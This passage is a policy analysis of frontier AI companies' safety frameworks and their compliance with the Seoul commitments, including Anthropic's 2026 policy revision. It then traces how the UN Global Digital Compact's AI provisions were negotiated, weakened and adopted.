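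Even frameworks that have the right headings vary considerably in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. A criterion that a framework did not mention received 0 per cent, and firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

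Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so companies often lost marks for lacking measures that at least one competitor had already written down.

These figures do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because the criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and require more than the companies promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. Still, several findings relate directly to particular clauses of the commitments.

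On clause II, eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for measurable thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. OpenAI did define severe harm in numbers, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Almost none described seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

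On clause III, Amazon scored 74 per cent for its description of security measures, which names specific encryption standards. xAI and Naver scored zero. No company scored above 50 per cent on the promise to halt development in clause IV. Four companies reached 50 per cent, including xAI, which said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. METR does not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, so the assessment depends heavily on how a reader interprets the word "may".

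A good framework is of little use if the company does not follow it. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a document that reports test results and limitations), although its framework committed it to share such results. A draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

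There is less evidence on conduct across the industry. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises made to the US government from 2023. The results are relevant to the Seoul text, which repeats those promises almost item for item in a list of "best practices" before its numbered clauses, although the two groups of companies only partly overlap. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent, but this probably understates what companies do, because they have good reasons to keep security details private.

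The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged companies against the Seoul promise itself. In February 2025 it found that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met all of the promise's components. Journal of Cyber Policy republished the findings in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company could fail this test by missing a single component, and the group published only nine days after the deadline, so the finding gives little indication of how far short each company fell.

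An independent review of each company would give better evidence than any of these scores. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how one could work. The reviewer identifies each commitment in the framework and can then grade it directly, but grades for vague commitments will depend heavily on interpretation. Alternatively, the company can turn each commitment into specific controls for the reviewer to check. Some companies have moved toward independent review. G42 has committed to annual external audits, and the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored provided for roughly annual reviews of whether the company followed its procedures, though not of whether those procedures worked.

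### Anthropic's 2026 revision and the Seoul wording

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and no longer commits it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

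Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help. According to Stelling and colleagues, the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

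The revision complies with the procedure in the Seoul text, which lets companies change their approach if they explain themselves publicly. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive explanation with changes other companies made without a clear justification.

Anthropic's policy conflicts in substance with clause IV because it lets the company continue for competitive reasons. The clause requires a process under which a company continues "only if" it judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold, and makes no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead. The best defence is that companies may define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", so Anthropic could count only the danger a model adds to what competitors have already released. But clause II refers to the risks "posed by a model or system", and a model does not become less dangerous because another company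 has built a similar one. The passage on evolving approaches doesn't resolve the conflict either, because if it allowed companies to drop the promise to stop, they could do so whenever they wanted.

Anthropic would break the second half of clause IV only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, not merely by changing its policy. No body has the authority to decide whether such a breach has occurred.

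Other companies have moved the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that outside reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. All four were among the six companies that had both halting conditions in December 2025. The reviewers were grading companies' wider safety practices for an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios reported that Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

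### How these texts answer the coverage questions

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Hiroshima code (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Frontier AI throughout its life | Advanced AI, before and after deployment | Frontier AI, but governments' frameworks only for available models | Frontier AI, including before release |
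| **Risks named** | Misuse, loss of control, cyber, biotechnology | Weapons, cyber, self-replication | Chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight | "Severe risks", which each company defines |
| **Who is obliged** | Governments, politically | Developers, voluntarily | Governments, politically | The companies that signed, voluntarily |
| **What they must do** | Cooperate on research and policy | Eleven actions, without thresholds | Work towards proposals on thresholds before Paris | Publish a framework by February 2025 and stop if risks are too high |
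| **Who checks** | Nobody | The OECD publishes companies' own reports | Nobody | Nobody with formal authority |

The company text contains the most demanding commitments but is the vaguest about which risks to guard against. It never mentions biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Most published frameworks do cover biological weapons and cyberattack, but companies can leave risks out. Cohere, for example, declined to cover autonomous or self-replicating systems because it considered the research on them immature.

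The texts in the table have narrow membership, and China joined only the Bletchley Declaration. Stelling and colleagues note that two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have neither signed the company commitments nor published a framework. Most UN members took no part in either summit, so they had no say over rules for systems that may affect them.

Enforcement has come from domestic and EU law. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that also covers internal use. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such penalties may also discourage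 precise commitments, since a company that promises only what it "may" do is harder to fine.

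## 2020 to September 2024: how the Global Digital Compact was negotiated

The talks on the Global Digital Compact were open to all 193 UN member states, including governments that had no part in the AI safety summits. AI was one of many subjects, which ranged from rural internet access to data protection. The first draft, in April 2024, had fairly specific plans for AI, including work on safety standards, a US$100 million fund and a scientific panel that would report twice a year. When governments adopted the Compact that September, they kept the panel and a global dialogue on AI but removed most of the detail.

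### From an anniversary declaration to a first draft

In September 2020, UN member states marked the organisation's 75th anniversary with a declaration that promised better digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres followed it with his 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a Global Digital Compact of shared principles. He suggested, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, that the UN, governments, companies and civil society could come together in a "multi-stakeholder digital technology track" and agree on the Compact at a Summit of the Future, but in the end only governments negotiated it.

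The UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Co-facilitators are diplomats who run the consultations, write the drafts and look for wording that every delegation can accept. They spent most of 2023 gathering views, and anyone could submit a written contribution until 30 April. Civil society, young people and academics had one consultation session, and companies and the technical community had another. Between March and June the co-facilitators also held eight thematic meetings, including one on AI and other emerging technologies.

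In May 2023 Guterres published a policy brief on the Compact. He proposed an expert advisory body on AI, which he set up that October, and called for safety and human control in how AI is designed and used. In September the co-facilitators, Rwanda and Sweden, reported that participants saw a need for a common understanding of AI risks. Zambia then replaced Rwanda for the negotiations.

The co-facilitators circulated an outline in February 2024 and consulted governments on 29 February and stakeholders on 1 March. They published the zero draft, the starting point for negotiation, on 1 April. Governments held readings in April and May. Revised drafts followed on 15 May (rev. 1) and 26 June (rev. 2).

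### The American and Chinese resolutions

Meanwhile, the United States and China were each promoting a General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted the American one, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024, eleven days before the zero draft. It adopted the Chinese one, resolution 78/311, on 1 July, five days after rev. 2.

The United States wanted wide agreement on what "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI means, while leaving regulation to each country. *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), the draft that became resolution 78/265, encourages governments to promote testing for risks during design and before deployment, tools for labelling AI-generated content, and channels through which users and third parties can report incidents. Governments would do this under their "distinct national regulatory" approaches, so the resolution would not require the United States to pass a law. It mentions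 "advanced" AI systems only in a clause on sharing information about good practice.

Much of the American text deals with poorer countries. It calls for training, funding and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that the technology's owner must consent. These passages probably helped win the support of developing countries, which hold most of the Assembly's votes.

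China's resolution focused on building AI capacity in developing countries, but it also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so that call can easily be read as an objection to those controls, although a non-binding resolution could not lift them. China had already backed talks on a new AI institution within the UN in an initiative it announced in October 2023.

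Some of the American wording in Resolution 78/265 ended up in the Compact. The resolution lists eleven stages in the life cycle of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and the adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* lists the same eleven in the same order. Both texts are limited to the "non-military domain". Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, also asked negotiators to use the resolution's language on human rights in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024).

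### What changed from draft to draft

Digital Watch reproduces the zero draft and rev. 1. The UN published rev. 2 as *Global Digital Compact* (2024). It never officially published rev. 3, but a copy is available as *GDC Rev 3* (2024). The table compares the drafts' main provisions on AI.

| Provision | Zero draft (1 April) | Rev. 1 (15 May) | Rev. 2 (26 June) | Rev. 3 (11 July) to adoption | Result |
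|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fifth objective** | Govern "emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" | Strengthen their international governance | Enhance their international governance | Enhance international governance of AI alone | Narrowed |
| **Scientific panel** | Reports every six months; early warnings | Also covers emerging technologies; reports without a schedule | AI only; yearly reports | AI only; assessments, but no reports specified | Weakened |
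| **Global dialogue** | Yearly, with stakeholders and AI safety institutes | Yearly contact group of government experts | Yearly, between governments, with stakeholders' input | Governments and stakeholders; no frequency | Weakened, but stakeholders restored |
| **Shared safety standards** | Harmonise them | Make them interoperable | Make them interoperable | Share best practices instead | Removed |
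| **Human oversight of AI** | No specific commitment | General principle for all technology | Commitment to "robust human oversight" | Kept | Added |
| **Safeguards in model training** | None | None | Call on companies to include them | Kept | Added |
| **AI fund** | US$100 million in 2025 | US$100 million in 2025 | Fund without a sum | Secretary-General to propose financing options | Deferred |
| **UNESCO Recommendation** | Governments "adhere" to it | Named as a voluntary instrument | Taken "into account" | Taken "into account" | Weakened |
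| **Military AI** | Outside the work on safety standards | Not mentioned | Outside the AI efforts described | Outside the whole Compact | Excluded |

Under the zero draft, the yearly UN dialogue would have included government AI safety institutes and promoted standards developed through the "national AI Safety Summits". This would have given countries not invited to Bletchley or Seoul a way to discuss, and perhaps adopt, the summits' results. Rev. 1, six weeks later, no longer mentioned the summits.

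Rev. 1 replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group for government officials responsible for AI safety. This narrower body might have suited advanced AI better than a large public meeting, since officials can discuss test results and security problems more freely in private. It also left less room for companies and civil society than any other version, and rev. 2 removed it.

The drafters made the deepest cuts in rev. 3, which no longer called for the panel to issue yearly reports or for the dialogue to be held yearly. It also replaced governments' promise to support interoperable "safety standards as well as risk management" with a promise to share best practices, but kept a separate call on standards organisations to develop AI standards that "uphold safety". Over successive drafts, the drafters also weakened their description of the UN's role in AI governance, from "central"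 in the zero draft to "vital", then "critical", and finally "important".

Some of these cuts only postponed a decision. The drafts left the details of the panel and dialogue to a later negotiation, and the Assembly settled them in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The loss of the safety standards mattered more because no later process was planned for them.

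Removing the phrase "emerging technologies" from the fifth objective left AI in it but took out other subjects the phrase could have covered, such as quantum computing or biotechnology. The objective's verb also became weaker. Governments had first proposed to "govern" these technologies but ended up promising to "enhance" their governance.

Two changes went the other way. The adopted text keeps rev. 2's commitment to human oversight, as ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* shows. It also keeps the call on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models, which is notable because training happens before release. But that call appears in a passage about misinformation and hate speech, and has little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control.

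### Governments break the silence twice

The co-facilitators circulated rev. 3 on Friday 12 July under a silence procedure, which the General Assembly began using during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under this procedure, a draft counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the internet* explains that only passages that draw objections reopen for negotiation. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) says governments had 72 hours to object.

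Javier Surasky, a scholar who followed the negotiations on his blog, reported in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) that the EU, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that had objected to the draft by 16 July. The reopened passages, he wrote, included nearly all the main AI paragraphs and those on internet governance and follow-up. The range of objectors suggests that almost nobody was satisfied with the draft, rather than that one bloc was holding it up.

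The co-facilitators tried again with rev. 4 on 27 August, but two days later they announced that governments had broken the silence. Surasky (2024) reported that the objections this time came from Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India. Their complaints covered human rights, the role of stakeholders, internet shutdowns and the AI panel and dialogue. They also wanted the Compact to say that technology companies must respect the laws of the countries where they operate, and to prohibit unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions that one country or group imposes without Security Council approval. Surasky thought the demand on sanctions was a tactic to weaken the process.

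It is usually impossible to tell which government asked for which change to the AI text, because the published lists show who objected and which paragraphs were reopened, but not which objection reopened which paragraph. The largest cuts were already in Rev. 3, before either round of formal objections, so they must have come from earlier consultations, the last of which took place on 3 July.

The AI paragraphs changed little after that. Rev. 4 removed a line that allowed the panel's work to inform the dialogue. It also strengthened the wording on AI financing, requesting rather than inviting the Secretary-General to propose options, but specified that the financing must be "voluntary". The original US$100 million would also have come from voluntary contributions, so developing countries lost less from this condition than from the earlier removal of the fund.

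The text on internet governance changed more. Rev. 3 had dropped a reference to the Tunis Agenda from its main paragraph on the subject. The adopted Compact restored the reference and added "enhanced cooperation", the disputed phrase from 2005 on equality between governments. Iran and Russia had long favoured a stronger role for governments, but it is not clear who proposed the addition.

### What the different sides wanted

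Surasky's description of the talks is second-hand but fits the two resolutions. He reported that the United States and China clashed over how to develop AI, that the EU was more inclined than either to restrict it, and that developing countries wanted it treated as a global good. He also heard of disagreements inside the Group of 77, which negotiates together with China.

The United States' own resolution is the best evidence of its position. It wanted broad principles and testing before deployment, with regulation left to national governments. It also had the most to lose from a strong UN role, because it hosts most of the leading developers and already had influence over AI through the G7 and the safety summits. A larger UN role was attractive to China because it had joined only the Bletchley Declaration, took no part in the G7, and could count on support from many developing countries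 at the UN.

The Group of 77 wanted money, technology and an equal voice. It got a principle in rev. 3 on providing developing countries with finance, training and technology transfer, but the same draft dropped the AI fund, leaving little means of putting the principle into practice.

Russia mainly wanted governments to be in control. It objected to non-governmental organisations taking part in the work of the UN human rights office, and eventually distanced itself from the entire Compact.

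Companies took part in the consultations, and the zero draft proposed that they help pay for the AI fund. Business groups such as the International Chamber of Commerce mainly asked governments to build on existing forums and avoid duplicating them. Negotiators called on companies to publish auditable reports and develop accountability frameworks, but never included a duty specific to developers of advanced AI.

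Civil society groups wanted stronger human rights language and were increasingly angry about the process. Unlike the zero draft and the first two revisions, rev. 3 reached them only through a leak. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, organisations complained that the UN had not published rev. 3, although they had spent "countless hours" on the process over two years. That month, Veni Markovski of ICANN told a mailing list that further negotiations would be "among member states only". He could list the reopened internet paragraphs but did not yet know what governments objected to. The DNS Research Federation wrote that the wider community was "entirely blind" to the disagreements.

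Governments could reasonably answer part of this complaint. Only states vote in the General Assembly, which had to adopt the Compact, and stakeholders had already had over a year to comment. But stakeholders lost access just when governments began trading one paragraph against another, and without seeing the drafts they could not warn anyone about badly worded clauses.

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, critics also complained that each revision from the closed talks had become vaguer to win consensus. The table largely supports this complaint for AI, with human oversight as the main exception.

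### The Russian amendment and the vote

The Compact's adoption was in doubt until the last moment because governments had to adopt it together with the Pact for the Future. More than ten states had earlier objected to the Compact under the silence procedure, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reported that Guterres arrived at the summit on 22 September with three speeches, for approval, rejection or an unclear result.

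Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, then proposed an amendment adding a paragraph to the Pact, which stated that governments must drive the UN's decisions and that the organisation must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The amendment was not aimed at the AI clauses. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) names Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. One of Russia's two stated reasons was the lack of transparency in the negotiations. Civil society groups had made the same complaint, though they wanted more influence for non-governmental organisations and Russia wanted less.

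The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment, a procedure that lets the Assembly set a proposal aside without voting on its content. Mexico supported the motion, which passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the seven were Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. India had objected to rev. 4 but did not vote with the seven.

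The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus, so no government had to vote on the AI clauses. Vershinin said Russia was distancing itself from that consensus, but this had no effect on the adoption. The 143 votes show only that these governments did not want to reopen the Pact that day, although they are sometimes taken as a measure of support for the Compact.

### What the expert advisory body had recommended

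The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres had set up in October 2023, published its final report three days before the summit. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but served as individuals. They held 18 thematic meetings with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. The report reflects a majority consensus, so not every member agreed with every point.

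The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. Seven countries belonged to all of them, which was the maximum possible because only G7 members could fully join one of the initiatives, a statement by G7 ministers. The sample excluded UNESCO's Recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions, so the 118 countries had agreed to some texts on AI, but they had no part in the initiatives through which wealthier governments were doing most of their work on safety.

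The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, which overlap only partly with the Compact.

| Recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly reports, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | A panel, with no reports specified | Accepted, details deferred |
| Policy dialogue twice a year, including voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | A dialogue, with no frequency and no sharing of incidents | Accepted in part |
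| AI standards exchange | A call on standards organisations to work together | Left out |
| Network of centres for building AI capacity | Encouragement of partnerships | Left out |
| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options | Deferred |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Left out |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request to propose an office for digital technology as a whole | Deferred |

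The panel, dialogue and fund were all in the zero draft more than five months before the report came out, so the overlap does not mean that governments were following the report. The Advisory Body had issued an interim report in December 2023, and the experts and drafters worked for the same Secretary-General and had heard many of the same arguments. The fund is the only recommendation that the Compact's negotiators explicitly mentioned, in the request for financing options.

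The proposal to share incidents would have been the most useful for advanced AI. It would have let governments report AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded" their capacity to respond. Even a voluntary arrangement might have created a place to report incidents and a habit of doing so. It would still have been far weaker than the duty to report nuclear accidents, since a government could have withheld an incident without breaking any commitment.

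The experts did not propose binding rules for AI developers either, so the negotiators are not solely to blame for leaving them out. The Advisory Body considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. It wrote that AI might later require more authority, including monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute. It did not specify what evidence would show that the risks had become acute enough, or who would decide.

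## What the adopted Global Digital Compact says about AI

Of the adopted Compact's 74 paragraphs, 14 deal specifically with AI. In them, governments commit to the panel and the dialogue, and make looser promises about training, standards, funding and human oversight. A few passages elsewhere, mostly about digital technology in general, could also apply to advanced AI.

The Compact's five objectives are to close digital divides, widen access to the digital economy, keep the online world safe and respectful of human rights, make national rules on data compatible, and enhance international governance of AI. One of its principles describes the Compact as "development-oriented" and rooted in the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan for economic and social development. This helps explain why the AI paragraphs focus more on who benefits from the technology than on what could go wrong with it.

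### The AI paragraphs

In paragraph 50, governments recognise the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI, with full and equal representation of all countries. In regulation, "risk-based" usually means that riskier systems face stricter rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans some uses, places heavy duties on others and leaves most alone. The Compact has no risk categories, so a government could describe almost any policy as risk-based. Paragraph 51 gives a better idea of which risks the negotiators had in mind. It mentions AI's effects on sustainable development and on "the well-being and rights of individuals", but not threats to international security.

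The strongest wording is a promise in paragraph 53 to "govern artificial intelligence in the public interest". The rest of that paragraph is about languages and cultures, local data, jobs and the environment.

Governments also promise to support interoperability, meaning that different national rules can work together. For instance, a company might test a model once and have regulators in several countries accept the result. But under paragraph 55(b), governments will pursue this by sharing best practices and promoting common understanding, so none has to recognise another's tests or change its own law.

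Capacity-building takes up the most space. Under paragraphs 60 to 63, governments encourage partnerships on training programmes, open models, data and computing power, with more investment from companies and foundations. They also promise "triangular cooperation", in which a donor country or international organisation supports a project between developing countries. Capacity-building could help with safety, since a government without technical staff cannot judge a developer's claims. Paragraph 55(c) lists governing AI among the abilities countries should gain, but the detailed paragraphs that follow cover building and using it.

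Governments call on standards organisations to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Such standards are not binding unless a law or contract requires them. In paragraph 59, governments promise to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, but the paragraph concerns systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity, not AI safety in general.

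The panel and the dialogue are the most concrete commitments. In paragraph 56, governments commit to establishing a panel within the UN, with balanced geographic representation, to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also commit to starting a dialogue among governments and stakeholders alongside existing UN meetings. In paragraph 57, they ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, during the session that ended in September 2025, to settle the details. Costa Rica and Spain held these roles by November 2024, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries. In paragraph 63, governments ask the Secretary-General to propose ways of financing AI capacity-building in the same session.

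### Three promises compared

Governments were much more precise on some other subjects in the full United Nations text. The table compares the oversight clause with one on internet access and one on the statistics countries use to track development.

| | Internet access, 11(b) | Development data, 45(b) | Human oversight of AI, 55(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Connect the remaining 2.6 billion people | Increase the available data by 50 per cent | "Promote" transparency, accountability and oversight |
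| **Who must act** | Governments, with development banks and companies | Governments | Governments |
| **By when** | 2030 | 2030 | No date |
| **How anyone would know** | Count the people still offline | Compare with a baseline, which the text does not give | No measure |

Even the first clause commits governments only to developing financing mechanisms and incentives for connecting people, so they could keep the promise while many people stayed offline, though everyone would be able to see the shortfall. IT-Online reports that an ITU programme for digital development reached $100 billion in pledges in 2026. The ITU has a platform for tracking the pledges, but the organisations that made them still have to deliver the projects.

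By contrast, a government could satisfy the AI oversight clause by holding a conference. If it did nothing, critics would have trouble showing that it had failed, because the clause sets no deadline. It is also unclear whether "robust human oversight" means an employee watching a system's output, a company board approving a release or a regulator inspecting the developer. Paragraph 64 of the Compact also lets governments implement it in line with their national policies and priorities.

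Each of the Compact's other four objectives has commitments that begin "We commit, by 2030", but the AI objective has none. The only deadlines under the AI objective are for appointing the co-facilitators and for the Secretary-General's financing proposals.

Oversight is harder to count than internet connections, but governments set a date for something similar. In paragraph 17(c), they promised to agree by 2030 on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes the result so far as a framework of more than 250 good practices, linked to measurable outcomes and with a public progress tracker. Nine countries were implementing it and another 16 had asked for help. The Fund paid for this work, so it has an interest in presenting it well,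 and a request for help does not show that a country has adopted safeguards. Still, governments could have included a similar clause on AI. Those that host advanced AI developers could have promised, for example, that by 2030 a public body would have the power to examine those developers' safety tests.

### Passages that could reach advanced AI

Four passages could apply to advanced AI, depending on how generously one reads them. A generous reading gives each passage the widest meaning its wording allows, while a strict reading holds governments and companies only to what the words require. The Compact is not binding, so no court will choose between these readings, but a government could still cite a passage to defend a domestic law or to argue that the UN should discuss a subject.

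#### Unknown risks

In paragraph 3, governments recognise that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". They also recognise a need to identify and mitigate risks. A broad reading would cover loss of human control over AI, which would threaten humanity, though experts dispute how likely it is. That reading would also support acting before the evidence is complete. On a stricter reading, the paragraph is an introductory remark that doesn't name any danger or assign anyone a task.

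Paragraph 3 contains no duties, as the strict reading holds, but its subject matter is broad enough to include loss of control, as the generous reading holds. A government that tried to keep loss of control off the UN's agenda as too speculative would have difficulty reconciling that position with the paragraph.

#### The life cycle

Paragraph 8(i) is the best evidence that the Compact covers digital technologies before their release. In it, governments promise that their cooperation will advance a responsible, accountable and transparent approach to the whole life cycle of these technologies, "with effective human oversight". That life cycle includes pre-design and testing, whereas an earlier draft listed only design, development, deployment and use.

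The paragraph could be read generously to mean that a developer should have effective oversight of a model while training it and using it internally. On a stricter reading, it is a principle for cooperation between governments, and it lists testing and sale as stages of the life cycle without requiring either.

#### Human rights due diligence

In paragraph 25(a), governments call on developers to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life cycle. Human rights due diligence comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company identifies how its activities could harm people's rights, acts to prevent that harm, checks whether its action worked and reports on it.

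The paragraph does not specify any tests. Since the right to life is a human right, a generous reader could conclude that a developer should find out before release whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. But a company could also do what governments asked by assessing discrimination and privacy, the more familiar subjects of such work, without testing for dangerous capabilities.

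The Compact contains a stronger promise by governments themselves. In paragraph 23(b), they commit to establishing safeguards against harm to human rights, including "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". This could support a law on advanced AI. However, it covers harm "arising from the use of" technologies, which on a strict reading excludes models still in training. Outside help is also limited. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) criticises negotiators for reducing the UN human rights office's advisory service to one available only "upon request".

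#### Open AI models

The Compact's support for open AI models could increase some of the risks of advanced AI. Anyone can download and modify these models, which makes them valuable to countries that cannot afford to train their own. In paragraph 17(a), governments commit to developing, disseminating and maintaining open models by 2030, alongside open-source software, data and standards. This is the only commitment in the Compact that both mentions AI and has a 2030 deadline.

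Under paragraph 17(a), AI models should be "safe and secure" and benefit society, and under paragraph 14, digital public goods should "do no harm". These conditions could be read generously to mean that governments did not commit to spreading a model that would substantially help an attacker. On a strict reading they have little effect, because the text has no test for harm and makes no one responsible for applying one. An assessment after release would also come too late, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have copied them. The negotiators were probably thinking mainly of smaller models for local languages, health and farming, where the benefits are clearer and the dangers lower, but the wording does not distinguish between models by capability.

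### What the Compact leaves out

The Compact has no separate category for advanced AI. It does not use the terms "frontier", "general-purpose" or "foundation model", and it sets no threshold for a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. All its AI provisions therefore apply equally to a translation tool and to the most capable model.

The Global Digital Compact does not mention loss of control, deception by AI systems, self-replication, or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It mentions cyberbullying but not cyberattacks. Many of the same governments had warned about biotechnology, cybersecurity and loss of control in the Bletchley Declaration less than a year earlier, so ignorance does not explain these omissions.

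The text also contains no requirement to evaluate a model before release, protect its weights, give outside testers access or stop if testing shows unacceptable danger. It does not provide for reporting AI incidents, although governments do call on social media platforms to let users report violations of platform policies and promise to build data systems for early warning of disasters.

Other calls on companies come closer to the subject but have a different purpose. In paragraph 32(b), governments ask technology companies and developers to create accountability frameworks with "auditable public reports". A developer could meet this request by publishing its safety framework and hiring an auditor to check it. But the paragraph is in a passage on online safety, so a company could equally respond with a report on how it handles abusive content.

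The Compact covers everything from school internet connections to data protection, so a detailed safety regime would have been out of place in it. The negotiators also created a panel that can examine risks the text does not name. These are good reasons for leaving out technical thresholds, but they do not explain why governments could not add a sentence naming the dangers.

### The non-military limit

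Paragraph 4 limits the Compact to the "non-military domain", so neither its promises nor its calls on developers apply to military AI. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, where governments agreed, in the chapter on peace and security, to keep assessing the risks of military AI.

The Compact does not define "military", which makes its scope unclear for general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a model, sells it to the public and then adapts it for a defence ministry. A sensible reading is that the Compact applies to the original model and the public version but not to the ministry's version. Possible military use alone should not exclude a model, because almost any capable model could be useful to an army. But if the ministry had paid for the training from the start, its government could argue that the entire project was outside the Compact.

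The limit also means that whether a danger is covered depends on who causes it. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is a civilian matter if a criminal carries it out, but not if an armed force does. Intelligence agencies are harder to classify because some belong to defence ministries and others do not. Governments have the information needed to settle such questions but little reason to share it, so each would probably decide for itself what counts as military.

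### Who has endorsed the Compact

Paragraph 66 invites companies and other organisations, which cannot join the Compact as states do, to endorse it. By the end of 2024 it had 315 endorsements from 93 countries, according to the South Centre. *The Global Digital Compact Year 1*, a set of slides from the UN's digital office (UN ODET), gives a total of more than 600 in November 2025. The target was 1,000 by the end of that year, and the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 3* lists it as still in progress.

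The November 2025 version of the United Nations' public list of organisations endorsing the Compact includes the chip designer Arm, the IT company NTT Data, the security company Kaspersky and the Wikimedia Foundation, along with many small consultancies and campaign groups. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or DeepSeek. The UN warns that new endorsements may take time to appear, so some of these companies may have endorsed the Compact but not yet been listed.

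Most of the American developers missing from the list had signed the Seoul commitments, which are far more demanding. One possible reason is that in Seoul two governments approached particular companies and announced their names together, while the UN openly invited endorsements of the Compact through a webpage. Endorsement is voluntary and involves no outside checks on a company, so more signatures from developers would not by themselves change how they build or test models.

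### The digital office and the progress tracker

The General Assembly approved the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) in December 2024. The office opened on 1 January 2025 under Amandeep Singh Gill, previously the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. The South Centre reports strong opposition to the office during the Compact negotiations, partly because governments feared it would duplicate the ITU's work. ODET coordinates UN bodies, advises the UN's leaders and supports the Compact's implementation, but has no authority over governments or developers.

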